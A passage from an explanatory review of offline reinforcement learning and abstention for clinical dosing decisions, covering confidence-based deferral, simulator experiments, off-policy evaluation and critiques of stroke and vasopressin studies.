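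Deferral can also help with confounding if the clinician can see what the records lack. Gao and Yin make this assumption in their work on confounding-robust policies for human–AI teams, according to Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues. A related approach for two treatments calculates an interval for the difference between them and defers if it includes zero. With 20,000 patients, the interval for the low dose's advantage over no drug is 1.6 to 5.8 percentage points when it accounts only for chance. If hidden factors could also bias the comparison by 5 points in either direction, the interval widens to −3.4 to 10.8, which includes zero, so the system defers.

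The 5 points are an assumption, so more records would not remove them. The approach also helps only if clinicians use what they see. If they withheld the drug from patients who looked well, deferring to them continues that practice, whether they were right or had misread the signs.

### Answer rate and error

Whichever trigger a hospital uses, it must decide how many unanswered cases to accept in return for fewer errors. Rajesh, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care*, measured this trade-off for children at two groups of clinics in Uganda. A language model read the clinic notes and proposed combinations of anti-seizure drugs. The model learned from 50 patients in Cohort A by writing and revising its own instructions, and the researchers kept five versions of those instructions. The system's confidence in a prescription is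 the weighted support for that prescription across the five versions.

| Cases answered | Cohort A: answer rate | Cohort A: agreement with physician | Cohort B: answer rate | Cohort B: agreement with physician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence at least 0.95 | 14% | 97% | 18% | 99% |
| Confidence at least 0.90 | 33% | 94% | 40% | 96% |
| Confidence at least 0.85 | 56% | 86% | 56% | 92% |
| All | 100% | 70% | 100% | 75% |

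Agreement is much lower on the last cases to be answered than the overall averages suggest. In Cohort A, lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.85 adds answers for another 23 per cent of all cases and reduces overall agreement from 94 to 86 per cent. Agreement on the added cases must therefore be only about 75 per cent, so their stated confidence of 0.85 to 0.90 is too high.

Under a rule published by Chow in 1970, which Sawarni and colleagues cite as the origin of research on abstention, a system abstains when the expected loss from an error exceeds the loss from abstaining. A hospital should therefore set its threshold by the error rate among the cases the threshold adds, not the average across all answered cases. Suppose one wrong prescription counts as much as five specialist reviews. At a threshold of 0.85, there are 14 errors per 100 answered cases, equivalent to 70 reviews, so answering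 all 100 is better than reviewing them all. But the added cases have about 25 errors per 100, equivalent to 125 reviews, so deferring those cases is better.

Rajesh and colleagues caution that they chose these thresholds using the same data on which they report their results. A clinic would have to fix its threshold in advance and keep checking it as its patients change. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its error rate is below 1 per cent, a system needs about 300 answered cases without an error, or about 1,200 patients if it answers for 25 per cent of them.

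Agreement with a physician does not show that the patient did well, and the researchers note that local prescriptions also reflect cost and supply. The cases in which the system is confident are probably the easier ones. At the third visit in Cohort A, one of the system's top three suggestions matched the physician's choice for 97 per cent of patients on a single drug, compared with 73 per cent of those on a combination. A system like this may save specialists time on routine prescriptions but help little with difficult ones.

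### Asking for a measurement

Some abstentions would be unnecessary if the system had one more piece of information. For example, if an insulin system lacks a recent potassium result, a blood test may settle the matter faster than a specialist could. Deferring to a specialist makes more sense when the system has too few records of patients given a high dose, because no test on this patient can show how others would have responded to it.

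Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, tested whether language models can tell when to ask for more information. They showed three models 50 synthetic diagnostic cases with 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent of the evidence, which gave 200 situations. Each model could give a diagnosis, ask for one more item or defer to a clinician. The models did not all choose the same action in 137 situations. Qwen asked for more information in half of the cases where it already had all the evidence.

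When Qwen asked for an item that existed, it gave a diagnosis 68 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent when it received a random item instead. But its diagnoses were no more accurate, at 65 and 67 per cent respectively. Choosing its own question may only have made the model more likely to answer.

Yang and Wu also compared this with a version of Qwen that could only decide or abstain. With the added option to ask, Qwen corrected or deferred 14 of its 32 wrong diagnoses, but no longer gave 43 of its 105 correct ones. Fifteen abstentions became correct diagnoses, and the overall rate of wrong diagnoses hardly changed. The study tested diagnosis rather than dosing, but a dosing system with the same option would need a similar comparison with plain abstention, one that also counts the delay while staff wait for a result.

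### Abstaining while the infusion runs

Unlike withholding a diagnosis, withholding a dose recommendation may change the patient's condition, because a pump left running keeps delivering the old rate. In the insulin data that Frost and Harris extracted, maintaining the infusion is one of the 16 actions, and it may be the worst of them if the patient's glucose is falling quickly. An unchanged infusion must meet the same standard of support and safety as any other dose before it can serve as a fallback. If it does not, the system must call a clinician or switch to a protocol, and the designers should specify how long the old rate may continue if nobody responds.

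Repeated decisions also make a low abstention rate add up. Eghbali and colleagues divided the first 72 hours of ventilation into 18 four-hour windows. If a system abstained independently on 5 per cent of decisions, the chance of at least one abstention during those 72 hours would be

$$1-0.95^{18}\approx 0.60.$$

In practice the abstentions would cluster, because a patient who is unusual at one decision is likely to be unusual at the next. At the extreme, 5 per cent of patients would get no recommendations and the rest would get all 18. The answer rate is 95 per cent whether abstentions are clustered or scattered, but clinicians would have to make every decision for a few patients in the first case, and one or two decisions for most patients in the second. If abstentions were independent, limiting them to 5 per cent of patients would require a rate of about 0.3 per cent per decision, or one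 in 350.

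## Experiments on simulated patients

In a simulator, researchers can give a dose that clinicians almost never gave and observe the outcome. In the 200-patient example, they could give the high dose to 1,000 simulated patients. If only 50 survived, a conservative method would have been right to reject the dose, but if 950 survived, rejecting it would have led to avoidable deaths. Few researchers run this kind of test. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reviewed 50 healthcare studies of offline reinforcement learning and found that 45 relied on past records alone, two used a simulated environment and three were prospective trials in people.

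Simulators are either *mechanistic* or *learned*. A mechanistic simulator calculates the effect of a dose from equations for known physiology. A learned simulator is a model that is fitted to patient records and predicts the next state from the current state and the action.

### Less low glucose, but less time in range

The UVA/Padova simulator is a mechanistic model of how people with type 1 diabetes respond to meals and insulin. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts it as a substitute for animal studies before human trials. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Safer Blood Glucose Control*, Emerson, Guy and McConville (2022) used its 30 virtual patients to test BCQ, CQL and a third conservative method, TD3-BC, which adds an imitation term to the policy's training objective.

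The logged data came from a PID controller, a standard formula that sets the insulin rate based on how far glucose is from its target, how long it has been off target, and how fast it is changing. The researchers tuned the controller to each patient and added random noise to its doses. Each policy learned from about 208 days of one patient's data and then controlled that patient's insulin for ten simulated days.

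| Method | Time in range (70–180 mg/dL) | Time below range |
|---|---|---|
| PID controller | 61.6% | 0.4% |
| CQL | 56.2% | 0.1% |
| BCQ | 65.8% | 1.0% |
| TD3-BC | 65.3% | 0.2% |

Compared with the PID controller, CQL reduced time with low glucose by about 4 minutes a day, but it also reduced time in the healthy range by 78 minutes, nearly all of which became time with high glucose. Low glucose is the more immediate danger, but patients on the PID controller already spent far less time with it than the recommended limit of 4 per cent. BCQ increased both time in the healthy range and time with low glucose, while TD3-BC increased the former and reduced the latter. All three methods stay close to the recorded doses, but their effects on low glucose differed.

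CQL might have done better with a different penalty, but Emerson and colleagues left all methods at their original settings because tuning them would have meant trying doses on patients. It is also doubtful that CQL carries less risk than the PID controller, as their overall risk score suggests, because CQL scored worse in each of the three equal-sized age groups.

The study did not test an offline learner that lacked protection against unsupported doses, so it can't show how much harm the conservative methods prevented. An online learner, trained by trial and error, drove glucose to physiologically impossible levels in 13.3 per cent of test runs, while the offline methods never did.

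### Fewer records and worse examples

Emerson and colleagues trained TD3-BC on different amounts of data. With about 21 days of records, its time in range was poor, but with about 100 days it beat the PID controller. With more than 1,000 days, its time in range was 2.2 percentage points higher than the controller's, a gain no larger than the 3.7 points from 208 days in the main comparison.

The quality of the recorded decisions mattered more. When TD3-BC learned from the records of a controller with only the 20th-best settings, it still improved on that controller, with 3.9 points more time in range and 4.7 points less time below it. But its time in range was 13.2 points lower, and its time below range 8.1 points higher, than when it learned from the best controller. That increase in time below range is alone twice the recommended limit and amounts to almost two extra hours of low glucose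 a day. Because TD3-BC stayed close to the recorded doses, it kept much of the weaker controller's harm.

Missing glucose readings also lowered TD3-BC's time in range, which fell by 7.3 points when the sensor sometimes failed for up to 30 minutes. The researchers had filled the gaps with the target glucose value, so the policy received the same input for a missing reading as for one exactly on target. Abstaining when a reading is missing might have prevented some of this loss.

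Adding noise to the controller's doses gave the learners a wider range to learn from. *End-to-end Offline Reinforcement Learning for Glycemia Control* (2023) objects that results from such data cannot be expected to carry over to real records, and calls the simulator an overly simplified benchmark. Emerson and colleagues could have tested conservatism more directly by deleting every record above a certain dose, retraining the methods, and trying the deleted doses in the simulator.

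### Records regrouped into fixed time steps

The way researchers prepare records can make a dose look supported when nobody gave it. Hospital staff measure and act at irregular times, but most learning methods are designed for regular time steps, so researchers often average the records over fixed windows. Of the 50 studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, 43 used data regrouped into regular time steps.

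Suppose an insulin infusion runs at 4 units an hour for two hours and then stops for two hours. Averaging over the four hours gives 2 units an hour, a rate the patient never received. Similarly, if glucose was 3 mmol/L for half of a window and 9 for the other half, the average of 6 gives no sign of the dangerous low. A conservative method measures support in the averaged data, so it would treat the 2-unit rate as a real dosing decision.

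Regrouping can also make cause and effect appear reversed. To avoid using measurements taken after an action, researchers usually pair each action with measurements from the previous window. But staff often react within minutes. In the records of 12,238 intensive-care patients on insulin infusions, the median time from a high glucose reading to a rate increase was 14 minutes. In more than 70 per cent of cases, the reading and the insulin change it triggered fell in the same window, so the reading appeared to be a result of the change.

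Frost and colleagues tested the consequences in the UVA/Padova simulator, which they altered so that decisions came at random intervals of 10 minutes to two hours. A program trained by trial and error took the clinician's place. They used a version that performed 70 to 80 per cent as well as its best, to leave room for improvement. This version generated 10 million ten-minute steps of data from 18 virtual patients, or about 190 years of treatment. The researchers then trained IQL, CQL and a pure imitation method on the original data and on versions regrouped into steps of 10 minutes, two hours or four hours, and tested the resulting policies on six new patients.

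When trained on the original data, IQL and CQL clearly outperformed the stand-in clinician. With four-hour steps, every method did worse than the stand-in, and up to 60 per cent worse than models trained on the original data. The score combined glucose risk with a large penalty for reaching an extreme level, which ended the run. Pure imitation was the most dangerous method, and nearly every run ended this way when it learned from two-hour or four-hour averages. IQL and CQL reached extreme levels less often, so they were safer than copying the records, but this study also lacked an unprotected offline learner for comparison.

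Off-policy evaluation on the averaged data did not reveal the problem. It predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved in the simulator. On the original data, its predictions for IQL and CQL were reasonably accurate.

The effect may be larger or smaller in hospitals than in the experiment, because the experiment used random decision times, whereas clinicians tend to act sooner when a patient deteriorates. The experiment also did not vary the number of records, and few hospitals could match its 190 years of treatment from 18 patients.

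### Learning with and without a penalty

Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026) did include an unprotected learner in *MedGym*. They built a simulator for each of 110 sepsis patients by combining simplified physiological equations with a neural network fitted to that patient's record. A program trained by trial and error on each simulator then generated the logged data, which consisted of five treatment courses per patient, each with 20 decisions over 96 hours.

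The researchers compared ordinary deep Q-learning, CQL and guarded CQL, which is a simplified version of Yan and colleagues' guardian. They tested the policies on ten patients, using training data from 100 other patients, ten similar patients, or the test patient alone. Each cell in the table gives the final SOFA score, a measure of organ dysfunction where lower is better, and the share of time with blood lactate below a safety limit of 4 mmol/L.

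| Method | 100 other patients | Ten similar patients | Same patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-learning | 9.3; 79% | 7.7; 89% | 7.8; 84% |
| CQL | 7.0; 84% | 7.6; 87% | 6.6; 99% |
| Guarded CQL | 7.1; 90% | 7.0; 90% | 5.8; 99.9% |

With data from 100 other patients, CQL's final score was 2.4 points better than deep Q-learning's. With data from ten similar patients, the two were almost equal. The guard improved the score with data from similar patients and with the patient's own data, but not with data from the 100 other patients. The lactate figures varied so much between the ten patients that differences of a few percentage points mean little, except for the two conservative methods trained on the patient's own data.

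Both conservative methods did best with 100 decisions from the test patient, even though the largest data set had 10,000 decisions from other people. A hospital has no past decisions for a new patient. Conservatism reduced the harm from learning offline, but none of the offline policies matched the program that produced the data, which had a final score of 5.2 and kept lactate safe throughout.

Wang and colleagues also ran a smaller test with 15 training patients and 15 different test patients. After training on all 15, deep Q-learning had a final score of 9.8, CQL 9.1 and guarded CQL 8.9, so CQL's advantage shrank to 0.7 points. The program that produced the data also did worse on these patients, scoring 6.9, so the smaller data set may not be the reason.

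Their guard measures support by a decision's distance from the centre of all recorded states and actions, which is easy to compute but can be misleading. If half of the patients received no drug and half received a high dose, a medium dose would lie at the centre and count as well supported, although nobody received it. The researchers also separately measured the distance from each decision to the nearest recorded one. This distance was smallest for guarded CQL and largest for deep Q-learning.

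In *Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices*, Tumay, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested a density penalty for patients with a heart pump. Clinicians lower the pump's level in steps as the heart recovers. The data came from 379 patients, whose records averaged 65.5 hours. The researchers used these records to train a neural network, which they call a digital twin, to predict the next hour's blood pressure, heart rate and other measurements at a given pump level.

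Their method, CORMPO, changes the reward to

$$r(s,a)-\lambda\big(\tau-\log\hat p(s,a)\big),$$

where $\hat p$ estimates how common a combination of state and action is in the data, $\tau$ is a cut-off and $\lambda$ sets the strength. Combinations below the cut-off lose reward, and those above it gain some, so the policy has an incentive to do what is common as well as to avoid what is rare.

Over six simulated hours, CORMPO earned a physiological reward of 0.69, compared with 0.56 for the clinicians' own decisions and 0.42 for the same type of learner without a penalty. CORMPO also made far fewer abrupt changes in pump level. But in this experiment its reward included a separate penalty for abrupt changes, so the density penalty may not explain the whole gain.

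An experiment on noisy synthetic data isolates the density penalty better, because the researchers set the other reward adjustments to zero. CORMPO scored 1.22 with the penalty and 1.06 without it. A method that penalises uncertain predictions instead scored 0.95. Tumay and colleagues argue that penalising uncertainty also discourages well-recorded treatments if patients' responses to them vary naturally.

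CORMPO's caution may have slowed weaning. On a score that rewards lowering the pump level while the patient is stable, CORMPO got 0.17 and pure imitation got 0.35, although imitation had a much lower physiological reward. The researchers did not vary the number of patients. They report that noise in the data reduced CORMPO's reward by 0.08 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for the learner without a penalty, but they used different penalty settings for the clean and noisy data, so the comparison does not show how well a single version of the method withstands noise.

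### When the simulator comes from the same records

A simulator fitted to the 200 patients in the invented example would predict that nearly everyone survives the high dose, because the only recorded recipient survived. A policy that chose the high dose would therefore do very well in the simulation. Simulating 1,000 patients instead of ten would make the result look more precise without adding any evidence about the dose.

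The heart-pump simulator has this weakness too. Tumay and colleagues show that their data are sparse for unstable patients at low pump levels, the situation that premature weaning creates. The simulator's average error was 4.9 when the pump level stayed the same and 7.5 when it changed. When given the clinicians' actual decisions, it mostly predicted higher rewards than those calculated from the real patients' measurements, by up to 60 per cent. The researchers also used this simulator both to choose CORMPO's penalty settings and to evaluate it, which favours their method.

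The equations in MedGym give its predictions some structure beyond the data, but each patient's simulator still depends on a single recorded course of treatment. Wang and colleagues caution that results in MedGym may not carry over to patients. Learned simulators also make it hard to compare conservative and unprotected methods fairly. An unprotected policy is more likely to choose treatments for which the simulator has few records, and the simulator's errors may make the policy look better or worse than it is.

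A mechanistic simulator provides a more independent check because its equations determine the effect of a dose even if that dose is not in the log. But Emerson and colleagues note that almost no glucose simulator includes exercise, stress or illness, yet the intensive-care patients in the insulin records of Frost and Harris were all seriously ill. For heart pumps, Tumay and colleagues decided against existing physiological models because these often predict a single fixed response, are unsuitable for long simulations and omit other treatments such as surgery and drugs.

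Simulated logs also contain little or no confounding, because the program that chose the doses had much the same information as the learner. Good results on these logs therefore do not show how well a method performs when clinicians act on signs they never record.

None of these four studies allowed a policy to abstain. The glucose simulator would suit a test of abstention, because the PID controller could take over whenever the policy's preferred dose had too few comparable records. Researchers could then vary the minimum number of records and measure how the answer rate, time in range and time below range change.

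## Estimating a policy's value from records, and how the estimate misleads

Most researchers have no trusted simulator of their patients, so they judge a new policy from the records of patients whom clinicians treated without it. This method, called off-policy evaluation, relies on the patients who happened to get the treatment the policy would have recommended. The further a policy departs from past practice, the fewer such patients there are, so the evaluation is weakest for the recommendations that a cautious system would withhold.

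### Importance sampling and effective sample size

*Importance sampling* gives more weight to patients whose recorded treatment the new policy would be likely to choose. The weight for patient $i$ is

$$w_i=\prod_t\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

At each decision $t$, this divides the new policy's probability of the recorded action by the behaviour policy's probability, and it multiplies the results over all decisions. If $G_i$ is the patient's total reward, the estimated value of the policy is

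$$\hat V=\frac{\sum_i w_iG_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

This version is *weighted importance sampling*. The ordinary version divides by the number of patients instead of the total weight.

A policy might give the high dose to half of the 200 patients at random and no drug to the rest. Each patient recorded as receiving no drug then gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, the low-dose patients get zero, and the one high-dose patient gets 0.5/0.005, or 100. The estimated survival rate is 0.85, and the one high-dose patient supplies half of the total weight.

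The *effective sample size* measures this imbalance:

$$\text{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

It is roughly the number of equally weighted patients that would give an estimate of the same precision.

| Policy | Estimated survival | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| No drug for everyone | 0.70 | 180 |
| High dose for 10%, no drug for the rest | 0.73 | 69 |
| Low dose for everyone | 0.74 | 19 |
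| High dose for half, no drug for the rest | 0.85 | 4 |
| High dose for everyone | 1.00 | 1 |

In this example, the policies with the best estimates are supported by the least evidence. For a single decision, the effective sample size is the number of records divided by $1+D$, where $D=\sum_a(\pi-\pi_b)^2/\pi_b$ measures how far the policy $\pi$ departs from the logged policy $\pi_b$. The same $D$ determines the size of the gap in CQL's estimates. For the low dose, $D$ is 9.5, so the 200 records give an effective sample size of 200/10.5, or about 19.

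The usable sample shrinks quickly as the number of decisions grows, because the weights multiply. If clinicians make the policy's choice 95 per cent of the time, independently at each decision, only 0.2 per cent of 120-decision courses of treatment match the policy throughout.

A large effective sample size does not prove that the policy has support in the records. Suppose a policy gives half of the patients no drug and the other half a very high dose that nobody in the records received. The weighted estimate is 0.70 and the effective sample size is 180, but both come only from the no-drug half. The problem is visible in the average weight, which is 0.5 when it should be close to 1.

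The weights also depend on a model of how often clinicians give each dose. If that model puts the chance of the high dose at 0.1 per cent instead of 0.5 per cent, the estimate for the half-and-half policy rises from 0.85 to 0.95. Researchers often cap large weights to limit such swings. A cap of 10 lowers the estimate to 0.73 and raises the effective sample size from 4 to 78, but that estimate is for a policy that gives the high dose to only about 9 per cent of patients.

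### Fitted Q-evaluation and doubly robust estimation

*Fitted Q-evaluation* (FQE) uses a model of outcomes instead of weights. It trains an action-value function for a fixed policy, moving each $Q(s,a)$ towards

$$r+\gamma\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s')\,Q(s',a').$$

FQE uses the same Bellman target as ordinary Q-learning, except that the policy's own choice replaces the maximum. FQE therefore does not select the most overrated action at every step, but the policy may already have done so. If a policy waits at the earlier decision and then gives half of the patients the high dose, FQE values waiting at 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 1.00 = 0.85. For a dose that nobody received, FQE returns whatever the model extrapolates, and it has no equivalent of the effective sample size to show that the data do not support the estimate.

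*Doubly robust estimation* combines the two approaches. For a single decision, the estimate is

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}=\frac1n\sum_i\Big[\sum_a\pi(a\mid s_i)\hat Q(s_i,a)+w_i\big(r_i-\hat Q(s_i,a_i)\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the outcome model's prediction, and the second corrects it with the weighted errors on recorded patients. With enough data and no confounding, the result is right if either the outcome model or the weights are right. For a sequence of decisions, the estimator repeats the correction at each one. *Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) applied the approach to the choice between adding vasopressin and adding epinephrine to norepinephrine.

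Suppose the outcome model predicts survival of 0.70 without the drug and 0.60 with the high dose, so the predicted survival under the half-and-half policy is 0.65. The single high-dose survivor, with a weight of 100, adds 100 × (1 − 0.60)/200 = 0.20, which brings the estimate back to 0.85. All three estimators now give 0.85 because they depend on the same chance survival. If one patient in 20 actually survived on the high dose, the policy's true survival rate would be about 0.38.

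Abstention makes a policy much easier to evaluate. If the system withholds its high-dose recommendations and leaves those decisions to clinicians, the effective sample size rises from 4 to 195 because the policy closely follows past practice. Its estimated survival is 0.70. The records can support that estimate, but they cannot show whether withholding the recommendations raised or lowered survival.

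### A stroke registry with an effective sample of 94

*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) provides the most detailed demonstration on real records. Rhee, who works for the medical AI company JLK, used a registry of stroke patients at 20 South Korean hospitals. The main analysis covers 44,894 patients admitted after treatment guidelines changed in 2018. The policy chose among six combinations of drugs that prevent clots, with or without a statin, once in the acute phase and once at discharge.

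Weighting the records gave little basis for evaluating the primary policy, although it came from a conservative method, CQL with $\alpha$ at 4. The policy chose the clinicians' treatment for 62 per cent of patients in the acute phase and 71 per cent at discharge, but the effective sample size was 93.6 patients, or 0.21 per cent, far below the 10 per cent that Rhee takes as the minimum. One cause was that the policy recommended an anticoagulant without a statin much more often than clinicians did, who prescribed it for only 2.5 per cent of patients.

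The largest weight, over two decisions, was about $10^{15}$. A weight that large is possible only if the model of clinicians' behaviour assigned a probability of at most about one in $10^{15}$ to the treatment course the patient received, so the model was almost certainly wrong about that patient.

Rhee used FQE as the least problematic option. Across about 450 training runs, the policy's gain estimated from the learner's own action values was 5 to 131 times the FQE estimate. Rhee also checked FQE against a doubly robust estimate with weights capped at 10. The two estimates differed by 0.055, about eight times the gain estimated by FQE.

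That gain depended on how Rhee defined the reward. The standard reward came mainly from the patient's score three months after the stroke on the modified Rankin Scale, which runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). A second version added a penalty if the patient got markedly worse within 72 hours. Rhee then trained a model to predict each patient's outcome from 743 measurements that excluded treatment, and subtracted the prediction, so that the reward measured how much better or worse the patient did than expected. This step, called *residualisation*, can apply to the final outcome, the early penalty or both.

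| Reward | Estimated gain over clinicians | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-month outcome | +0.0069 | +0.0001 to +0.014 | 0.048 |
| With penalty for early worsening | +0.0101 | +0.006 to +0.014 | 0.0002 |
| With penalty, prognosis removed from final outcome only | −0.0065 | −0.011 to −0.002 | – |
| No penalty, prognosis removed from final outcome | +0.0033 | −0.001 to +0.008 | 0.132 |
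| With penalty, prognosis removed from both | +0.0025 | −0.002 to +0.007 | 0.291 |
| One-year outcome | +0.0133 | +0.006 to +0.020 | 0.001 |
| One-year outcome, prognosis removed | −0.0004 | −0.005 to +0.004 | 0.843 |

With the same registry and algorithm, the policy could look better than clinicians, worse, or no different. Even the gain of 0.0101 equals only 0.06 points on the Rankin scale, and Rhee treats one full point as the smallest difference that matters to patients.

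The first result was fragile before any correction. Rhee tested 14 reward designs, and a p-value of 0.048 is not significant after adjusting for that many attempts. The result also lost significance when Rhee treated only the three random seeds as independent, rather than all 15 training runs, which share patients.

The second result did survive the adjustment, and it passed a common check for confounding called the E-value, which measures how strongly a hidden factor would have to be associated with both the treatment and the outcome to explain the result away. Rhee calculated a high E-value, 18.37, but had to convert the gain to a risk ratio with a non-standard formula that divides the gain by its standard error. The E-value therefore grows as the estimate becomes more precise, even if the gain stays the same size. With another choice of standard error, it was 302.

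### How prognosis gets into the reward

A hypothetical drug with no effect shows how this can happen. Of 100 mild patients, 90 survive with or without the drug, and of 100 severe patients, 50 do. Clinicians give the drug to 10 of the mild patients and 80 of the severe ones. If the state leaves out severity, survival is 49 of 90 (0.54) with the drug and 91 of 110 (0.83) without it. A policy that never gives the drug then appears to raise survival from 0.70 to 0.83. Subtracting each patient's expected survival (0.9 if mild, 0.5 if severe) from their outcome brings both groups' averages to zero, and the apparent gain disappears.

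Conservative learning cannot correct this bias, because both actions are common in the data. With 90 records for the drug and 110 for no drug, BCQ would allow both at any ordinary threshold, and CQL would penalise them almost equally.

Rhee's comparison of five algorithm families is consistent with this but doesn't test it directly. With the same reward, CQL, BCQ and pure imitation showed no clear difference from clinicians, and IQL did slightly worse. The fifth method, Decision Transformer, only reproduced the clinicians' value and had no FQE result. Raising CQL's penalty from 0.5 to 8 made no consistent difference. Rhee ran the reward corrections only on CQL, so the study does not show how they would have affected the other methods.

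The gain vanished, but the reason is also less clear. Subtracting a baseline prediction should not change the gap between two fixed policies if the estimator is exact, because both policies treat the same patients with the same prognosis. In Rhee's study, however, several things changed at once. The prognosis model used 743 measurements and the policy's state had 421, so the subtraction may have supplied information about severity that the value estimate lacked. The learned policy changed with the reward, and its effective sample size rose from 0.21 to 2.5 per cent. The corrected reward also dropped separate terms for death and for a very good recovery.

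Rhee calls residualisation a stress test rather than an estimate of the treatment's causal benefit. It can remove real benefit along with prognosis, and when Rhee added known treatment effects to synthetic outcomes, residualisation removed about a quarter of them. Allowing for a loss of 27 per cent raises the estimate without the penalty from 0.0033 to 0.0045, which is still tiny. The study had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gain of about 0.006 with the corrected reward, so it cannot exclude a smaller one.

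A simpler comparison of patients with and without a statin, which did not use reinforcement learning, gave similar results. Removing the effect of prognosis cut the apparent benefit by 75 per cent overall, and by 90 per cent among the 22 per cent of patients who had a realistic chance of either treatment. A small benefit remained both overall and in this subgroup.

A sequential method also had little to learn from the registry. Of the 421 measurements, 98.3 per cent were practically the same at both decisions, and most patients already received the treatment that guidelines recommend. The null result is therefore weak evidence about drugs that clinicians adjust hour by hour.

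### Vasopressin for 87 per cent of patients

In septic shock, clinicians first give norepinephrine to raise blood pressure and may then add a second drug, vasopressin. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (JAMA, 2025), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues looked for the best time to add vasopressin. They trained a policy on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals. Each hour, for up to 120 hours, the policy recommended whether to start the drug.

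They then applied the policy to 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals. It recommended vasopressin for 87 per cent of them, whereas clinicians had given it to 31 per cent. It also recommended starting it at a lower median norepinephrine dose, 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute compared with 0.37 in practice. The adjusted odds of death in hospital were lower in hours when care matched the policy (odds ratio 0.81, 95 per cent interval 0.73 to 0.91). The reward estimated by weighted importance sampling was also higher under the policy, by 31 (15 to 52). In the smaller group of 628 patients from the original hospitals, the difference was 15 (−48 to 129).

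The records provide limited evidence about the policy because it advised vasopressin far more often than clinicians gave it. The policy would have started the drug in 8,884 patients (87 per cent) and clinicians started it in 3,186 (31 per cent), so at least 5,698 patients never received a drug that the policy advised. Both started it at some point in 2,362 patients, but in the same hour in only 338. The policy never advised vasopressin for another 1,333 patients. At most 1,671 treatment courses, or 16 per cent, can therefore match the policy from start to finish, and most of those provide no evidence about starting the drug. The effective sample size, which the main article does not give, could be much smaller.

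The records include some early starts. A quarter of the clinicians' starts came at norepinephrine doses of 0.17 or less. But a quarter of the policy's starts came at 0.08 or less, where there are fewer patients to learn from. Clinicians may also have had unrecorded reasons for starting so early.

The odds ratio of 0.81 avoids some of this problem because it compares single hours instead of whole courses. However, an hour in which neither the clinician nor the policy started vasopressin counts as a match, so the ratio does not isolate the effect of starting the drug. It also does not estimate what would happen if 87 per cent of patients received the drug.

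### Objections to the vasopressin study

In *OVISS*, a 2025 review on the intensive-care website The Bottom Line, Hrishee Vaidya points out that the learning algorithm could choose actions that clinicians never took in a given state, without penalty. Vaidya adds that weighted importance sampling relies on clear-cut cases in which the policy and clinicians agree, although advice matters more in difficult ones. Vaidya also asks how accurate the model of clinicians' behaviour was, and how many weights the researchers had to cap.

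The reward gave one point for each hour survived and subtracted 20 for a death. Vaidya works out that a patient who leaves intensive care after 24 hours therefore scores the same as one who dies there after 44. When Kalimouttou and colleagues gave the other components of the reward equal weight, the result was no longer statistically significant. The total difference of 31 is also hard to translate into lives, because the differences for the separate components are 25 to 35 each and do not add up to it.

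Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, focus on information missing from the policy's data, namely antibiotics, culture results and whether doctors had controlled the source of infection. They also object to the simple rules that the policy outperformed, such as waiting to add vasopressin until norepinephrine exceeds 0.7, when guidelines already discuss adding it at 0.25 to 0.5. Outperforming a rule that adds vasopressin late does not show that the policy is better than good current practice.

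A fairly weak hidden factor could explain the whole association between following the policy and fewer deaths. Kalimouttou and colleagues report an E-value of 1.46, so the factor could do this if it raised the chance of following the policy by 46 per cent and lowered the risk of death by the same ratio. By the same formula, a ratio of about 1.27 would be enough to bring the upper end of the interval to 1. When they added hospital characteristics to the analysis of the largest external group, the odds ratio was 0.87, with an interval of 0.75 to 1.01, which includes no effect.

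They also ran the analysis on an outcome the policy should not affect, whether death occurred in an odd or even hour, and found no association. This test is weak because an untreated source of infection can raise the risk of death without changing whether death occurs in an odd or even hour.

Randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs are less encouraging. Murray and colleagues cite a pooled risk ratio for death of 0.95 (0.87 to 1.04). This is closer to the odds ratio of 0.81 than it looks, because odds ratios exaggerate the effect when deaths are common. The conversion used for the E-value gives a risk ratio of about 0.90, which is within the trials' interval. The trials also tested the drugs rather than this way of timing vasopressin, so they neither confirm nor refute the policy.

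The claim about kidneys looks weaker. Kalimouttou and colleagues report an odds ratio of 0.47 for needing kidney replacement therapy, with an interval of 0.46 to 0.49. That interval is too narrow, because fewer than 2,000 patients in the external groups had the therapy at any time, which would give at best an interval of roughly 0.43 to 0.51. The analysis may have counted repeated hours from the same patients as separate evidence. *Early adjunctive vasopressin was not associated with a lower 7-day risk*, a study of patients with cirrhosis in two of the same databases, found an odds ratio of 1.30 (0.84 to 2.01) for early vasopressin. It studied different patients and made a different comparison, so it is only indirect evidence against the odds ratio of 0.47.

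Other commentators are more favourable. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (2025), a commentary for the European Society of Intensive Care Medicine, Müller and David call the study outstanding, though they note that the two largest trials found no survival benefit. Vaidya would welcome a bedside evaluation in which a human checks the advice. Kalimouttou and colleagues concede that confounding may have obscured the true effects, and say that randomised trials are needed before bedside use. A trial could begin with patients for whom the policy recommends starting the drug early and at least some clinicians already do so, with the policy making no recommendation for the rest.

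### One-hour and two-hour steps

The association with mortality also lost significance when Kalimouttou and colleagues used two-hour steps. Suppose the policy calls for vasopressin in the fifth hour and the clinician starts it in the sixth. This counts as disagreement with one-hour steps but as agreement with two-hour steps, because both hours then fall in the same step, even though the patient's care is the same. Longer steps also change the policy's inputs, since the researchers averaged repeated readings within each step.

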